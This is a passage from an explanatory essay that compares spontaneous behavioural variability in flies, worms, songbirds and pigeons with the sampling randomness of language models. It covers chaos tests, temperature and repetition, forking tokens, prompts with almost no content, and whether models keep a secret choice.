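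Some random models have a memory. The researchers built one kind, a cascade of ten levels in which each random process set the rate of the next through a filter. They measured how much the running total of the intervals fluctuated. When intervals are independent, the typical fluctuation grows with the square root of their number, which corresponds to an exponent of ½. The exponents for all three fly groups differed significantly from ½. The exponent for a cascade with a linear filter did not, while a cascade with a nonlinear filter had an exponent that differed from ½ but was still significantly smaller than the flies'. The result counts against these two cascades, and it led the team to suspect that the flies' turning came from a nonlinear process with some noise.

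### Deterministic chaos and the forecasting test

Nonlinear rules matter here because they can produce irregular behavior without any randomness. The standard example is the logistic map, which computes each value in a series from the one before:

*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *r x<sub>n</sub>* (1 − *x<sub>n</sub>*)

With *r* set to 4, two series that start almost together soon have nothing to do with each other:

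| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |

This is deterministic chaos. The rule fixes every value exactly, but any small error in the starting value grows until a forecast is useless. The Lyapunov exponent, *λ*, measures how fast the error grows. If two states begin a tiny distance *d*<sub>0</sub> apart, their distance after a time *t* is roughly *d*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*λt*</sup>. Errors grow if the exponent is positive and shrink if it is negative. For the logistic map with *r* = 4, the exponent is ln 2 per step, so an error doubles at each step on average. Eight doublings of 0.001 give 0.256, close to the last difference in the table.

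A chaotic system is predictable for a short time if the forecaster uses the right kind of rule. Maye and colleagues used a forecasting method called S-maps, which uses one part of a series to forecast another. When the method's setting *θ* is zero, it fits a single linear rule to all the past data. As *θ* rises, the forecast depends more heavily on past moments that resembled the present one, so the rule can differ from one situation to another.

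The logistic map shows why this detects nonlinearity. Plotting each value against the next gives a symmetric arch. The best single straight line through the arch is flat, so it doesn't help predict the next value, but short lines fitted to small stretches of the arch predict it very well. If forecasts improve as *θ* rises, the underlying rule is probably nonlinear.

The improvement was consistent but slight on the intervals between turns, where the forecasts were poor at every setting. It was larger on the raw torque recordings, where the forecasts were also much better. The paper presents this as firm evidence that the flies' turning comes mainly from a nonlinear process rather than an essentially random one.

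But neurons behave nonlinearly, so the result might have been trivial. To check, the researchers adapted a simulated agent with three parts, each following a noisy version of the logistic map. An activator drove a left-turn generator and a right-turn generator, which inhibited each other. The researchers removed the agent's sensory input, to match the white drum, and adjusted its settings by hand. One combination of settings produced a torque trace that looked like a fly's but had no nonlinear signature in the S-map test. Another, which made the generators unstable, produced the signature, but the trace no longer looked like a fly's.

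The flies showed the signature, but the agent, even with nonlinear parts, produced it only under unstable conditions. The team therefore inferred that there is instability in the fly's brain too. On this account, the proposed initiator is a small number of nonlinear processes that amplify tiny differences. The researchers still had no working model of it, because the agent never matched both features of the flies at once.

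### Weak points in the argument

The two versions of the agent differed in more than stability. When the researchers made the generators unstable, they also reduced the noise setting from 0.75 to 0.3. Less noise by itself makes a nonlinear rule easier to detect, so it may explain part of the difference in results. They also tuned only one kind of agent, so the stable version's failure does not show that every stable system would fail.

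A nonlinear signature also doesn't mean that noise is absent or unimportant, because a noisy nonlinear system can produce one too. Scripps Institution of Oceanography, where two of the scientists worked, claimed in a press release, *Methods Developed for Ocean Data Applied to Study of Fruit Flies and Free Will*, that such a signature occurs only where indeterminate behavior "is not due to noise but originates in their design". The paper's account is more careful and includes an inevitable noise component.

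Good forecasts also don't fully show how a system works. In *Optimizing Reservoir Computing for Reconstructing Ergodic Properties*, Kawano, Soroka and Stephens (2026) trained artificial networks to imitate the logistic map. Some of the networks forecast the next several values fairly well but produced the wrong long-term distribution of values when left to run. Similarly, a successful short-term forecast of a fly's torque is consistent with many possible mechanisms.

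The heavy tails have drawn the most criticism, though the criticism concerns animal research in general. *On the Origin and Characteristics of Noise-Induced Lévy Walks of E. Coli* warns that plotting a histogram on two logarithmic axes, the method used for the flies, is an unreliable way to find the exponent. It gives the example of the albatross, whose flights seemed to follow a power law. Researchers had measured the flights with a device on the leg that recorded wet and dry periods, and had counted the dry periods as flying. The pattern disappeared once they accounted for the dry periods the birds had spent sitting on their island.

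Ordinary noise can also produce similar patterns. *From Lévy to Brownian* describes a model based on the bacterium *E. coli* in which the only source of variation is slowly changing Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. In fly larvae, *Optimal searching behaviour generated intrinsically by the central pattern generator for locomotion* used a better method and directly compared six distributions. Mixtures of exponential distributions best fitted about 8 to 15 percent of the tracks, depending on the group, and power laws with a cut-off best fitted most of the others. The Lévy pattern may therefore be real in some animals, but the adult fly data do not establish it. Maye and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern would not identify a mechanism anyway.

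"Order in Spontaneous Behavior" is most questionable where it takes random noise as a sign that variability comes from outside the animal, and unstable nonlinearity as a sign that it comes from inside. The paper's introduction lists sources of noise inside the animal, including neural noise and chance fluctuations in the number of large molecules. Noise within a neuron is as internal to the fly as a chaotic circuit would be. The white drum provides evidence about whether the variation came from the surroundings, and the statistical tests about whether it had any order, but neither can rule out that a fly's neurons supply the noise and its circuits amplify and shape it.

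The paper comes close to this view when it says that brains do throw dice but control when, where and how. In some experiments, songbirds, pigeons and rats adjust how variable their own behavior is, and these experiments test for such control more directly than a time series can.

The samples were also small and selective. Each group had 13 flies, and the team included only uninterrupted 30-minute flights with at least 300 detectable turns. The results therefore describe vigorous fliers, and flies that stopped sooner might have behaved differently.

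### Neurons that produce spontaneous turns

Maye and colleagues said the next step was to find the neurons responsible. One hint came from earlier work on walking flies, in which inhibiting neurons that form the ellipsoid body, a structure in the center of the brain, changed the timing of movement from a heavy-tailed pattern to an ordinary one.

In *Abolishment of Spontaneous Flight Turns in Visually Responsive Drosophila*, Ferris, Green and Maimon (2018) looked for a difference between spontaneous and triggered turns by silencing a large, genetically defined set of neurons in tethered flies, but not the motor neurons. Spontaneous turns, both gradual and sharp, almost disappeared, but the flies still made two kinds of turn in response to what they saw. Ferris and colleagues traced the effect to neurons in the thoracic ganglion, a nerve center in the middle section of the body.

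In any experiment of this kind, as with Pavlov's dogs, the animals may be reacting to something the experimenter has overlooked. The flies in a white drum, for example, might be turning in response to a faint flicker. If so, their turns should survive whenever their visual responses do, but in this experiment the visual responses survived and the turns did not. The researchers tested only some kinds of visual response, and a sound or a smell could still play a part. Even so, this result is much stronger evidence of an internal source than the emptiness of the drum.

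Ros, Omoto and Dickinson (2024), in *Descending control and regulation of spontaneous flight turns in Drosophila*, studied descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. They imaged neurons' activity, switched neurons on with light, and destroyed them genetically. Only four descending neurons appeared to be sufficient to command a fruit fly's spontaneous turns in flight. Two serve right turns and two serve left turns, and each pair has one neuron that excites its targets and one that inhibits them.

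The team then used a map of the connections in the fly's brain to find a pair of large neurons, called VES041, that inhibit all four. Activating VES041 largely stopped the turns. Flies turn often while searching a small area and fly straighter when traveling a long way, and the team suggests that VES041 helps switch between these modes. If that is right, a fly has specific neurons for adjusting how often it turns spontaneously.

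A fly probably uses much of the same circuitry for spontaneous turns as for turns triggered by a stimulus. *A descending neuron correlated with the rapid steering maneuvers of flying Drosophila* (Schnell, Ros and Dickinson, 2017) reports recordings from a neuron that was active during both spontaneous and visually triggered turns. The neuron's activity accounted for some of the variation in how flies responded to the same moving scene. *Drosophila DNp03 descending neurons serve as a hub within a flight saccade network* (Croke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another type of descending neuron as a hub in the network for rapid turns.

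These studies locate the command, but they don't explain why a command neuron fires at one moment and not half a second later. The cause could be an unstable circuit of the kind Maye and colleagues proposed, noise in the neuron's own membrane, or both.

### Chaos in worm posture

The best evidence for chaos in animal behavior comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*. A few basic shapes, called eigenworms, account for most of the worm's postures, so a short list of numbers can describe its shape at any moment. Ahamed, Costa and Stephens (2019), in *Capturing the Continuous Complexity of Behavior in C. elegans*, used these numbers to reconstruct the state of the worm's behavior. Because a worm in a given shape may be moving either forward or backward, they combined several successive postures and chose the combination that best predicted the next movements.

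The result was a space of seven dimensions in which the worm's movement traces three kinds of loop, for crawling forward, crawling backward and turning. The worm keeps returning to these loops but never repeats them exactly. Ahamed and colleagues found two positive Lyapunov exponents, which means that small differences grow in two independent directions. Two later studies have found much the same:

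| Study | Movement | Largest exponent (per second) | Second exponent (per second) | Time for a small error to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahamed and colleagues | Crawling | 0.66 | 0.29 | 1.05 seconds |
| Tzepos and Magnes | Swimming | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.81 seconds |
| Kawano and colleagues | Crawling | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.88 seconds |

(The doubling times follow from the largest exponent.)

The swimming data come from *Examining the evolution of phase-space elements for C.elegans locomotion* (Tzepos and Magnes, 2025). They shone a laser-like beam through water containing a single worm and recorded the light at one point of the resulting pattern for 40 to 60 seconds. Nine of the ten recordings gave stable estimates of the largest exponent, ranging from 0.49 to 1.28. The agreement with Ahamed and colleagues is impressive because the two teams used different worms, equipment and mathematics. Kawano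 and colleagues provide a more limited check because they applied a new method to recordings that Ahamed's team had published.

Their method involves training an artificial network to continue the worm's movements by itself and then measuring how fast errors grow inside the network. At first it kept selecting networks that reproduced the distribution of postures well but were chaotic partly because of activity unrelated to the worm. The researchers had to exclude such networks explicitly before they could trust the exponents, because a tool for measuring chaos can also introduce it.

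A more basic problem is that these methods assume the movement comes from a deterministic system, an assumption Tzepos and Magnes state explicitly. Noise also drives similar states apart, so a positive exponent can't confirm that the system is deterministic.

*Searching for simplicity* (2010) describes the same animal fairly well with a random model, in which the crawling worm passes between four long-lived states. The model predicts that the waiting times before a reversal follow an exponential distribution, and the measured times did, with an average of 16.3 seconds. This pattern fits a simple Poisson process, which the fly experiment had ruled out for turns. The random and chaotic descriptions of the worm need not conflict, because a chaotic system can look random to someone who records only the reversals and ignores the posture in between.

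*Adaptive, locally-linear models of complex dynamics* (2018) gives some independent support to Maye and colleagues' proposal that animals operate near a point where small differences can grow. It divided recordings of crawling worms into windows of about a second and fitted a simple linear model to each. When the worms reversed, the fitted models crossed the boundary between stable and unstable dynamics. However, this was a different species and a different kind of movement from those Maye and colleagues studied.

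Surroundings also affect how complex behavior is. *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (2025) reports that six more dimensions appear in the worm's behavior when researchers add bacteria to its environment. In the same review, the biophysicist Greg Stephens describes an unresolved tension between this picture, in which a few variables interact nonlinearly, and power-law patterns that have no characteristic timescale.

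### How secure the main findings are

The best-supported property of spontaneous behavior in these studies is that it persists without a changing stimulus. Flies kept turning for half an hour in a white drum, and zebrafish larvae kept swimming in evenly lit water. *Muscles that move the retina augment compound-eye vision in Drosophila* describes a more drastic test, in which researchers silenced neurons at an early stage of the fly's visual system. The flies' retinas stopped following moving patterns, but the retinas still moved spontaneously during flight. According to *Wings of Change*, spontaneous changes in a tethered fly's torque can also be as large as those that a moving scene produces, or larger.

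The flies were still exposed to stimuli, however. They saw an unchanging bright white wall, and Maye and colleagues did not control sound. They also assumed that their flies were highly motivated to escape, and if so, the tether itself may have kept the flies active. A constant condition such as the wall or the tether could explain why a fly turns at all, but cannot explain why the fly turns left and then, two seconds later, right.

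The evidence for an internal origin is nearly as good and comes mainly from interventions. By acting on particular neurons, researchers have biased the direction of spontaneous turns in zebrafish and have removed, triggered and suppressed such turns in flies. *Intrinsic Activity in the Fly Brain Gates Visual Information during Behavioral Choices* extends this evidence to behavior that has a stimulus. Tethered flies saw one scene moving on the left and a competing one on the right, and they turned in one direction at a time, switching between the two. The paper concludes that the visual input alone did not produce the switching. This experiment is closer than an empty drum to the situation of a language model, whose prompt may leave two answers open.

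Experiments have only partly established that spontaneous behavior has structure over time. A fly does not turn with a constant probability, and its past turns carry some information about the next one. The experiments don't show whether that information comes from deterministic chaos, slow drift in a noisy system, or both, because the fly study did not test a random process whose rate drifts slowly and the worm studies assumed determinism.

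## Whether a model's variation has a structure of its own

Maye and colleagues concluded that a fly is more than an input-output device with noise, because its turns had an order over time that their random models lacked. Anyone with a copy of a language model could run the same tests on it, but the result would depend on which series of events they recorded.

### The fly tests applied to a model

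If an experimenter saved the random draw behind each token and marked every draw above 0.95, about one token in twenty would be marked, and the intervals between marks would resemble those of a Poisson process. Shuffling the intervals would make no statistical difference, and no rule would predict the next interval better than guessing the average. A random number generator that failed these tests would be faulty.

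The experimenter then marks every proper noun in the resulting text. Names cluster in passages about people and places and are rare in a passage about boiling an egg, so short intervals between names would tend to follow other short ones. Shuffling the intervals would destroy that order. On these tests the text would probably resemble the flies' behavior, even though its only source of randomness was a patternless series of draws.

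Independent chance events often produce orderly results when their effects accumulate. If a walker tosses a coin before each step, going north on heads and south on tails, she is always close to where she was a moment ago, even though the tosses are independent. In a language model, the chosen tokens accumulate in the context, and each one affects the probabilities of all later tokens.

A third series, in which the experimenter asks for the grey cat's name in 1,000 fresh conversations, gives a different result. Every answer starts from the same context with a new draw, so the list of names would be as patternless as the draws, with "Ash" in about 30 percent of the places. The variation between answers therefore has no order over time, and only the text within a single run does.

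So a test for structure cannot by itself distinguish a model from an animal. Asking where the structure comes from is more informative. In flies, some of it may come from identifiable neurons, such as the VES041 pair, which seems to adjust how often a fly turns. In models, researchers can change the temperature or stop training early to see how this affects the text.

### Correlations in generated text

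In human writing, words remain statistically related over long distances, and the relation weakens roughly as a power of the distance. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, looked for the same pattern in text from Pythia, a family of small open models. They supplied only the marker that opens a text, so the model had no topic to follow. They then replaced every word with its part of speech and measured how much more often two proper nouns occurred a given distance apart than chance would predict:

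*C* = *P*(both are proper nouns) − *P*(first is) × *P*(second is)

At a temperature of 0.4, *C* leveled off above zero, so one proper noun made another more likely at every distance the team measured. At a temperature of 1, *C* fell in proportion to the distance raised to the power −0.2, so doubling the distance reduced it by only about 13 percent. At 1.6 it fell much faster. When the team added up the correlations over whole texts, the total grew in proportion to the text's length below a temperature of about 1 and stopped growing above it. They interpret this as a phase transition, like the sudden loss of order in a magnet heated past its critical temperature.

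Nakaishi and colleagues repeated the measurements on copies of the model saved during training. An untrained network showed no transition at any temperature, while the pattern was already clear after 128 of the 143,000 training steps. The sampler worked the same way throughout, so the long-range order must come from what the network learned from human writing. They also report that the model matched real text best at a temperature of 1, and take this as evidence that natural language is at a critical point. Training fits the model to human text at that temperature, which makes the match less surprising.

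Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, had two somewhat larger models write long continuations of the opening of *Moby-Dick*, and compared the meanings of words rather than their parts of speech. He places the end of the repetitive phase at a temperature of about 0.8, but he sampled temperatures 0.3 apart, so the change could fall anywhere between 0.7 and 1. In that range, the correlations between word meanings followed a power law up to about 2,000 words. Over 6,000 words, no temperature gave a clear power law, so these small models did not reproduce the longest-range order of human writing.

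A power law need not indicate a phase transition, though. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) generated sequences from an artificial grammar instead of a neural network. Each symbol in the grammar produces two symbols on the level below, and the bottom level is the text. They computed the exact probability of every next token and applied the temperature formula to those probabilities. The correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tried.

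The shape of the tree explains this. Two tokens a distance *r* apart typically share an ancestor about log<sub>2</sub> *r* levels up. If each extra level multiplies the dependence between them by a fraction *q*, the dependence is roughly

*q*<sup>log<sub>2</sub> *r*</sup> = *r*<sup>log<sub>2</sub> *q*</sup>

which is a power law in *r*. With *q* equal to ½, the dependence falls as 1/*r*. Another artificial language, in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026), does have a phase transition, but its correlations follow a power law throughout one phase and not just at the boundary.

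The power law in Pythia's text is therefore weak evidence that language is near a critical point, since sentences and paragraphs also have a hierarchical structure. But the hierarchy does not explain everything Nakaishi and colleagues found. At low temperature, Pythia produced a plateau that the artificial grammar never did, and this plateau probably has more to do with repetition.

### Why text repeats at low temperatures and falls apart at high ones

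At a temperature of 0.1, one of Mikhaylovskiy's models wrote about something devouring a man, then a whale, then a ship, then a man again, and so on. Models get stuck like this because lowering the temperature makes a loop harder to leave. Suppose the text has entered a loop ten tokens long, and at every token the network assigns a 98 percent probability to the token that continues the loop and 2 percent to one that leaves it. At temperature 1, the chance of leaving during one pass is about 18 percent, so the loop lasts five or six passes on average. Halving the temperature squares the odds of continuing at each token, raising them from 49:1 to 2,401:1, and the loop then lasts about 240 passes on average. In practice it may last even longer, because a phrase that has occurred several times in the context usually becomes more probable.

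More probable text is not necessarily better. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) examines the most probable complete answer a model could give to a prompt. For some ordinary questions, such as how to start explaining mathematics to children, that answer was empty. For a prompt about getting a new puppy, it was an exact copy of the prompt.

High temperatures degrade text because the vocabulary is so large. If 100 sensible tokens share 99 percent of the probability equally and the other 49,900 share the remaining 1 percent, raising the temperature favors the second group, whose members are each very improbable but extremely numerous. Their combined share rises to about 27 percent at a temperature of 1.5 and about 69 percent at 2. Each misplaced token then enters the context, and the damage accumulates as the network has to continue a text unlike anything in its training data. At a temperature of 2.8,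 one of Mikhaylovskiy's texts had invented words in more or less recognizable sentences near the beginning, but only stray letters and punctuation by the end.

Some recent models rarely repeat themselves even at low temperatures. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest that large context windows and other techniques delay repetition until the text is longer than most tasks require.

### Where a random draw can change the outcome

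At ordinary temperatures, most draws make no difference, because one token leads by a wide margin. Entropy measures how open the choice is:

*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99 and 1 percent has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, while an even choice between two tokens has 1 bit. The network sets these probabilities, so it determines where in the text randomness can have an effect.

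An open choice may not matter, as when a sentence can continue with "big" or "large" and reach the same conclusion. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for tokens that do change the conclusion, which they call forking tokens. They hypothesized that a single token can sometimes lead to dramatically different text. To test this, they took one complete answer and generated new endings from the alternative tokens at each position. If 60 percent of the endings generated from before a token reach a certain conclusion, but only 10 percent of those generated from after it do, that token is a fork. This method shows where answers diverge, whereas generating many complete answers would show only that they differ.

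When a text could go in several directions, the network determines the possible continuations and their probabilities, and the random draw selects one. Crawling worms may have similar decision points, since models fitted to their movement became unstable when the worms reversed, and a small disturbance matters most at such a moment. But nobody has identified what determines the worm's course at these points.

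### Text from a nearly empty prompt

The closest equivalent to the fly's white drum is a prompt with almost no content. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used 36 such prompts, including "Actually,", "Let's break this down." and bare punctuation. They also left out the chat template, the standard text that marks which parts of a conversation are the user's and which are the model's. With the template, the output was often just a question about what the user wanted to discuss. They collected 16,000 texts from each of 16 open models, using the same sampler settings for all.

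The texts covered 123 well-populated subjects, from cooking to archaeology, but each family of models favored different ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27 percent of the time and mathematics 25 percent. Meta's Llama models most often wrote literature, at 9 percent. Religious text made up 4.6 percent of DeepSeek's output and less than 0.05 percent of GPT-OSS's. The Qwen models produced a distinctive cluster of multiple-choice exam questions. Because every model had the same kind of noise, these preferences must come from the networks, and ultimately from their training.

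The preferences were much less specific to individual models. On a scale where 1 means the same subjects in the same proportions, the two GPT-OSS models scored 0.94 against each other, although one is about six times the size of the other. Two versions of a large Qwen model, one of them trained to reason at length, scored 0.93. DeepSeek's models, however, differed more from one another. One of the GPT-OSS models also assigned the subject labels, which might have biased the comparison, but Kwon and Zou report that their main findings held with other labelers.

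Training a model to follow instructions seems to narrow its range. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a version trained further as an assistant. Each model answered eight prompts that left the topic open, 50 times per prompt. The assistant's topics were far more concentrated on every prompt, although both models ran at temperature 1.

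About 7 percent of Kwon and Zou's texts fell into a loop, and more than 96 percent of those were still repeating when they reached the length limit. This may be partly due to their use of top-*p* sampling with a threshold of 0.9. Once the next token in a loop had a probability above 90 percent, the software discarded every alternative, so the loop could not end. But the frequency of loops ranged from 1.9 percent for DeepSeek to 10.3 percent for Qwen under identical settings, so differences between the networks also mattered.

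Even a nearly empty prompt can influence the text. "Let's break this down." may well suggest a mathematical solution, and Kwon and Zou did find some differences between styles of prompt. But a constant prompt cannot explain why the text differs from one run to the next, just as the constant bright wall around the flies cannot explain why their behavior varied.

### Twenty questions and unstated choices

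Someone who gives different answers to the same question on two days has usually changed in some way in between, but a model that answers "Ash" on one run and "Pewter" on another need not have changed or had a different answer in mind each time. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to show why.

A user asks the model to think of an object without naming it, and then asks questions about it. A human player would settle on one object and answer every question about that object. The model instead produces each answer as it goes along, consistent with the previous ones. Suppose it has said that the object is not alive, is smaller than a car and belongs in a kitchen. When the user gives up and asks what it was, the model writes "a teapot". If the user regenerates that answer, the model may write "a whisk", which fits the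 earlier answers equally well and differs only because the random draw was different. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as keeping a set of possible objects "in superposition", though they do not claim that the network explicitly represents such a set.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this on two recent open models. He showed them ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. When he wrote into the context that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 percent. When the sampler picked an option and he added it to the conversation, the models kept to it in about 99 percent of cases.

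In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a test that never asks the model to reveal anything. They told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked, in separate conversations, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If the model had settled on a number before the question, the probabilities of "yes" would have to add up to one:

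Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(yes | "Is it *i*?") = 1

For 11 of the 17 models tested, the total was below 0.05 because the models almost always said no. Models with hidden reasoning did not do reliably better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64 and o3-mini 0.21. One version of GPT-4o had an apparently successful total of 1.09, but its total rose to 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20.

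Huang and colleagues' second test is harder to interpret. They asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. The model avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5 percent of games. When they told it the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, that figure rose only to 27.5 percent. Many of its failures were therefore ordinary mistakes in reasoning, and do not show that it had no object in mind.

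In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) offer a proof that an ordinary chat model cannot keep a secret word. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "jazz" and "fuzzy", and the player guesses the letter F. The correct reply depends on the secret word, but the model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word, so it rules out only a hidden choice that varies between games with identical conversations. It does not apply to a model that picks "jazz" in every game, because the network could work out the same word again at each turn. GPT-4o came close to this in the number game at a temperature of 0.1, when it said yes to 7 about 90 percent of the time and the total was 0.99.

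Hidden reasoning might seem to provide a place for such a choice, since a model can write "the word is jazz" in text that the user never sees. According to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discard that text after each turn. They tested four reasoning models in 50 games each, with and without keeping the hidden text. After four turns they copied the conversation, asked for the secret in one copy, and asked about five possible words in the others. A model succeeded if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The team also ran a version in which the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness:

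| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, reasoning discarded | Patient, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

Keeping the reasoning in context mostly solved the problem in Hangman but helped less consistently with the patient. This helps because the secret then affects the model's later replies like any other text in the context.

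*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that the values inside a network tend to settle on the eventual answer before the model writes it, even when that answer is wrong. But the network computes those values from the context, so they can differ between two runs only after the runs have received different text or sampled different tokens.

When a language model writes "Ash" on one run and "Pewter" on another, the network's activity is identical in both runs, apart from rounding, until the sampler has drawn the name. Searching the network for a counterpart to the zebrafish's hindbrain cells therefore could not reveal why the names differed.

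## Who controls how much behavior varies

A random draw can explain why two answers differ, but not how much they can differ. In most systems, a developer or user chooses the temperature, and nothing the model writes can change it. Many animals adjust how much their own behavior varies, and researchers have found a part of the songbird brain that produces this variability.

### A source of variation in the songbird brain

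A young male zebra finch learns to sing by trial and error. After hearing an adult's song, he makes highly variable attempts that gradually come to resemble it. He uses two brain pathways, one of which is the motor pathway. It runs from a cluster of neurons called HVC, which provides the timing, to another called RA, which drives the neurons for the vocal and breathing muscles. The other pathway loops through the basal ganglia, structures involved in learning movements, and reaches RA through a cluster called LMAN. Kao, Doupe and Brainard (2005) note in *Contributions of an avian basal ganglia-forebrain circuit to real-time modulation of song* that a bird needs the basal ganglia pathway to learn a song or to change it as an adult, but not to sing a song he already knows.

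Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) injected juvenile finches with a drug that stops neurons in LMAN from firing (*Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*). When the birds started singing again, usually within 30 to 90 minutes, each syllable sounded almost the same every time. Across 25 syllables from six birds, the average score for acoustic variability fell from 0.46 to 0.26. The juveniles' song was less variable than that of adults when they are not singing to a female. By the next day the drug had worn off and the variation had returned.

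The speed of the change matters because earlier researchers had destroyed LMAN permanently and then waited days for the birds to sing. In that time the connections in RA could have matured and made the song regular, but that is unlikely to happen within an hour. The drug might also have blocked nerve fibers that merely pass near LMAN, so the team tried a second drug that silences neurons without blocking passing fibers, and variability fell again. Injections into a neighboring cluster about a millimeter away had no significant effect.

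Recordings from LMAN were consistent with this. Neurons in the adult motor pathway fire in nearly the same pattern each time the bird repeats its song, with an average correlation of about 0.9 between repetitions. In juveniles, the average correlation for LMAN neurons that connect to RA was about 0.05. When Ölveczky and colleagues blocked the receptors through which LMAN excites RA, the song again became more regular. These receptors also serve other connections, so the team could not rule out that LMAN regulates noise arising within the motor pathway instead of supplying the noise itself.

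If LMAN does supply the variation, the finch's system closely resembles a language model's. The motor pathway would produce nearly the same song every time, as greedy decoding produces nearly the same text, and a separate structure adds variation mostly unrelated to the song. LMAN's activity does have some relation to the song, however. In 13 of the 17 LMAN neurons, the firing patterns differed significantly from copies that the researchers had shifted at random in time. Ölveczky and colleagues suggest that LMAN may also nudge the song toward the tutor's version. A language model's pseudorandom numbers don't depend on the text, so they can't make a better answer more likely.

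### When a finch varies its song

The amount of variation also depends on the situation. When a male sings to a female, his "directed" song has a steadier pitch and a slightly faster tempo than his other singing. According to *Singing-Related Activity in Anterior Forebrain of Male Zebra Finches Reflects Courtship Motivation*, females can tell the two apart and prefer to approach the directed song. LMAN neurons also fire less variably during directed song. Researchers often describe directed song as performance and other singing as practice, as does the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Practice Really Does Make Perfect*.

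*Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit* describes earlier work in which greater activity in LMAN made song more variable, and less activity or the loss of LMAN made it less variable. In this respect, LMAN resembles a noise source whose level is adjusted by other parts of the bird's brain.

Variation during practice appears to be useful. Even an adult finch's song, which seems fixed, differs slightly from one rendition to the next. Tumer and Brainard (2007), in *Performance variability enables adaptive plasticity of 'crystallized' adult birdsong*, asked whether this variation was random error the bird could not suppress or a means of learning. A computer measured the pitch of one syllable while a Bengalese finch sang, and played a burst of noise whenever the pitch fell on the wrong side of a threshold. The birds learned which way to shift the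 pitch from renditions that happened to be a little higher or lower, and so avoided the noise. Medical Xpress' *Songbirds offer clues to highly practiced motor skills in humans* (2007) describes such variation as a way to keep a skill accurate as the body ages.

A young finch's song becomes more regular as it matures, although LMAN, the source of the noise, stays connected. *A neural circuit mechanism for regulating vocal variability during song learning* reports that LMAN's input to RA hardly changes, while many connections from HVC to RA disappear and the remaining ones grow stronger. With so many weak inputs gone, LMAN may have fewer chances to tip an RA neuron into firing. Training can similarly reduce the effect of a sampler's noise. As the network learns to give the right token a much higher probability than the others, the same noise changes the outcome less often.

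### Pigeons that earn food by varying

A finch that varies its song less when singing to females might be following an inherited routine. An animal that learned to vary its behavior because it was rewarded for doing so would show more flexible control.

The psychologist Barry Schwartz concluded in 1982 that pigeons could not learn to vary their behavior for food. His pigeons pecked a left and a right key, and earned food if they pecked each key exactly four times in an order different from the previous trial's. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. They succeeded on only 36 percent of trials. But Page and Neuringer (1985) noticed that a bird pecking at random would have done even worse, so the procedure was penalizing the behavior it was meant to encourage. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight pecks, only 70 contain four of each, so random pecking would satisfy the four-peck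 rule about 27 percent of the time.

Page and Neuringer dropped the four-and-four rule and kept the requirement to differ from the previous trial. Pigeons now earned food on more than 90 percent of trials. In a harder version, a sequence had to differ from each of the previous 50. A bird choosing every peck by the toss of a fair coin would succeed with probability

(255/256)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.82

and the pigeons, too, succeeded on most trials. Since a bird would have to remember 50 sequences to meet the rule by deliberate avoidance, something close to random pecking was the easier solution.

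Another possible explanation was that the occasional missed meal caused all the variation, since animals tend to vary their behavior when an expected reward fails to arrive. Page and Neuringer tested this with a yoked control, in which the pigeons received food as often as before and in the same pattern, but no longer had to vary their pecking to get it. Their pecking became much more repetitive, so intermittent food was not enough to sustain the variation. In later experiments by Neuringer and others, pigeons could get food by varying or by repeating, and they did more of whichever earned more food.

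Psychologists agree that these procedures make animals more variable, but disagree about what the animals learn. Neuringer proposed that an internal random process generates the responses and that reward can make them more random, much as it can make a pigeon peck harder or faster. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, think that ordinary learning about individual sequences is enough. If the bird repeats a sequence within 50 trials after it earned food, the repeat goes unrewarded and that habit weakens, while a sequence the bird has not tried for a long time earns food and becomes more likely. This cycle prevents any sequence from becoming dominant, so the pigeon looks random without having learned to be variable as such.

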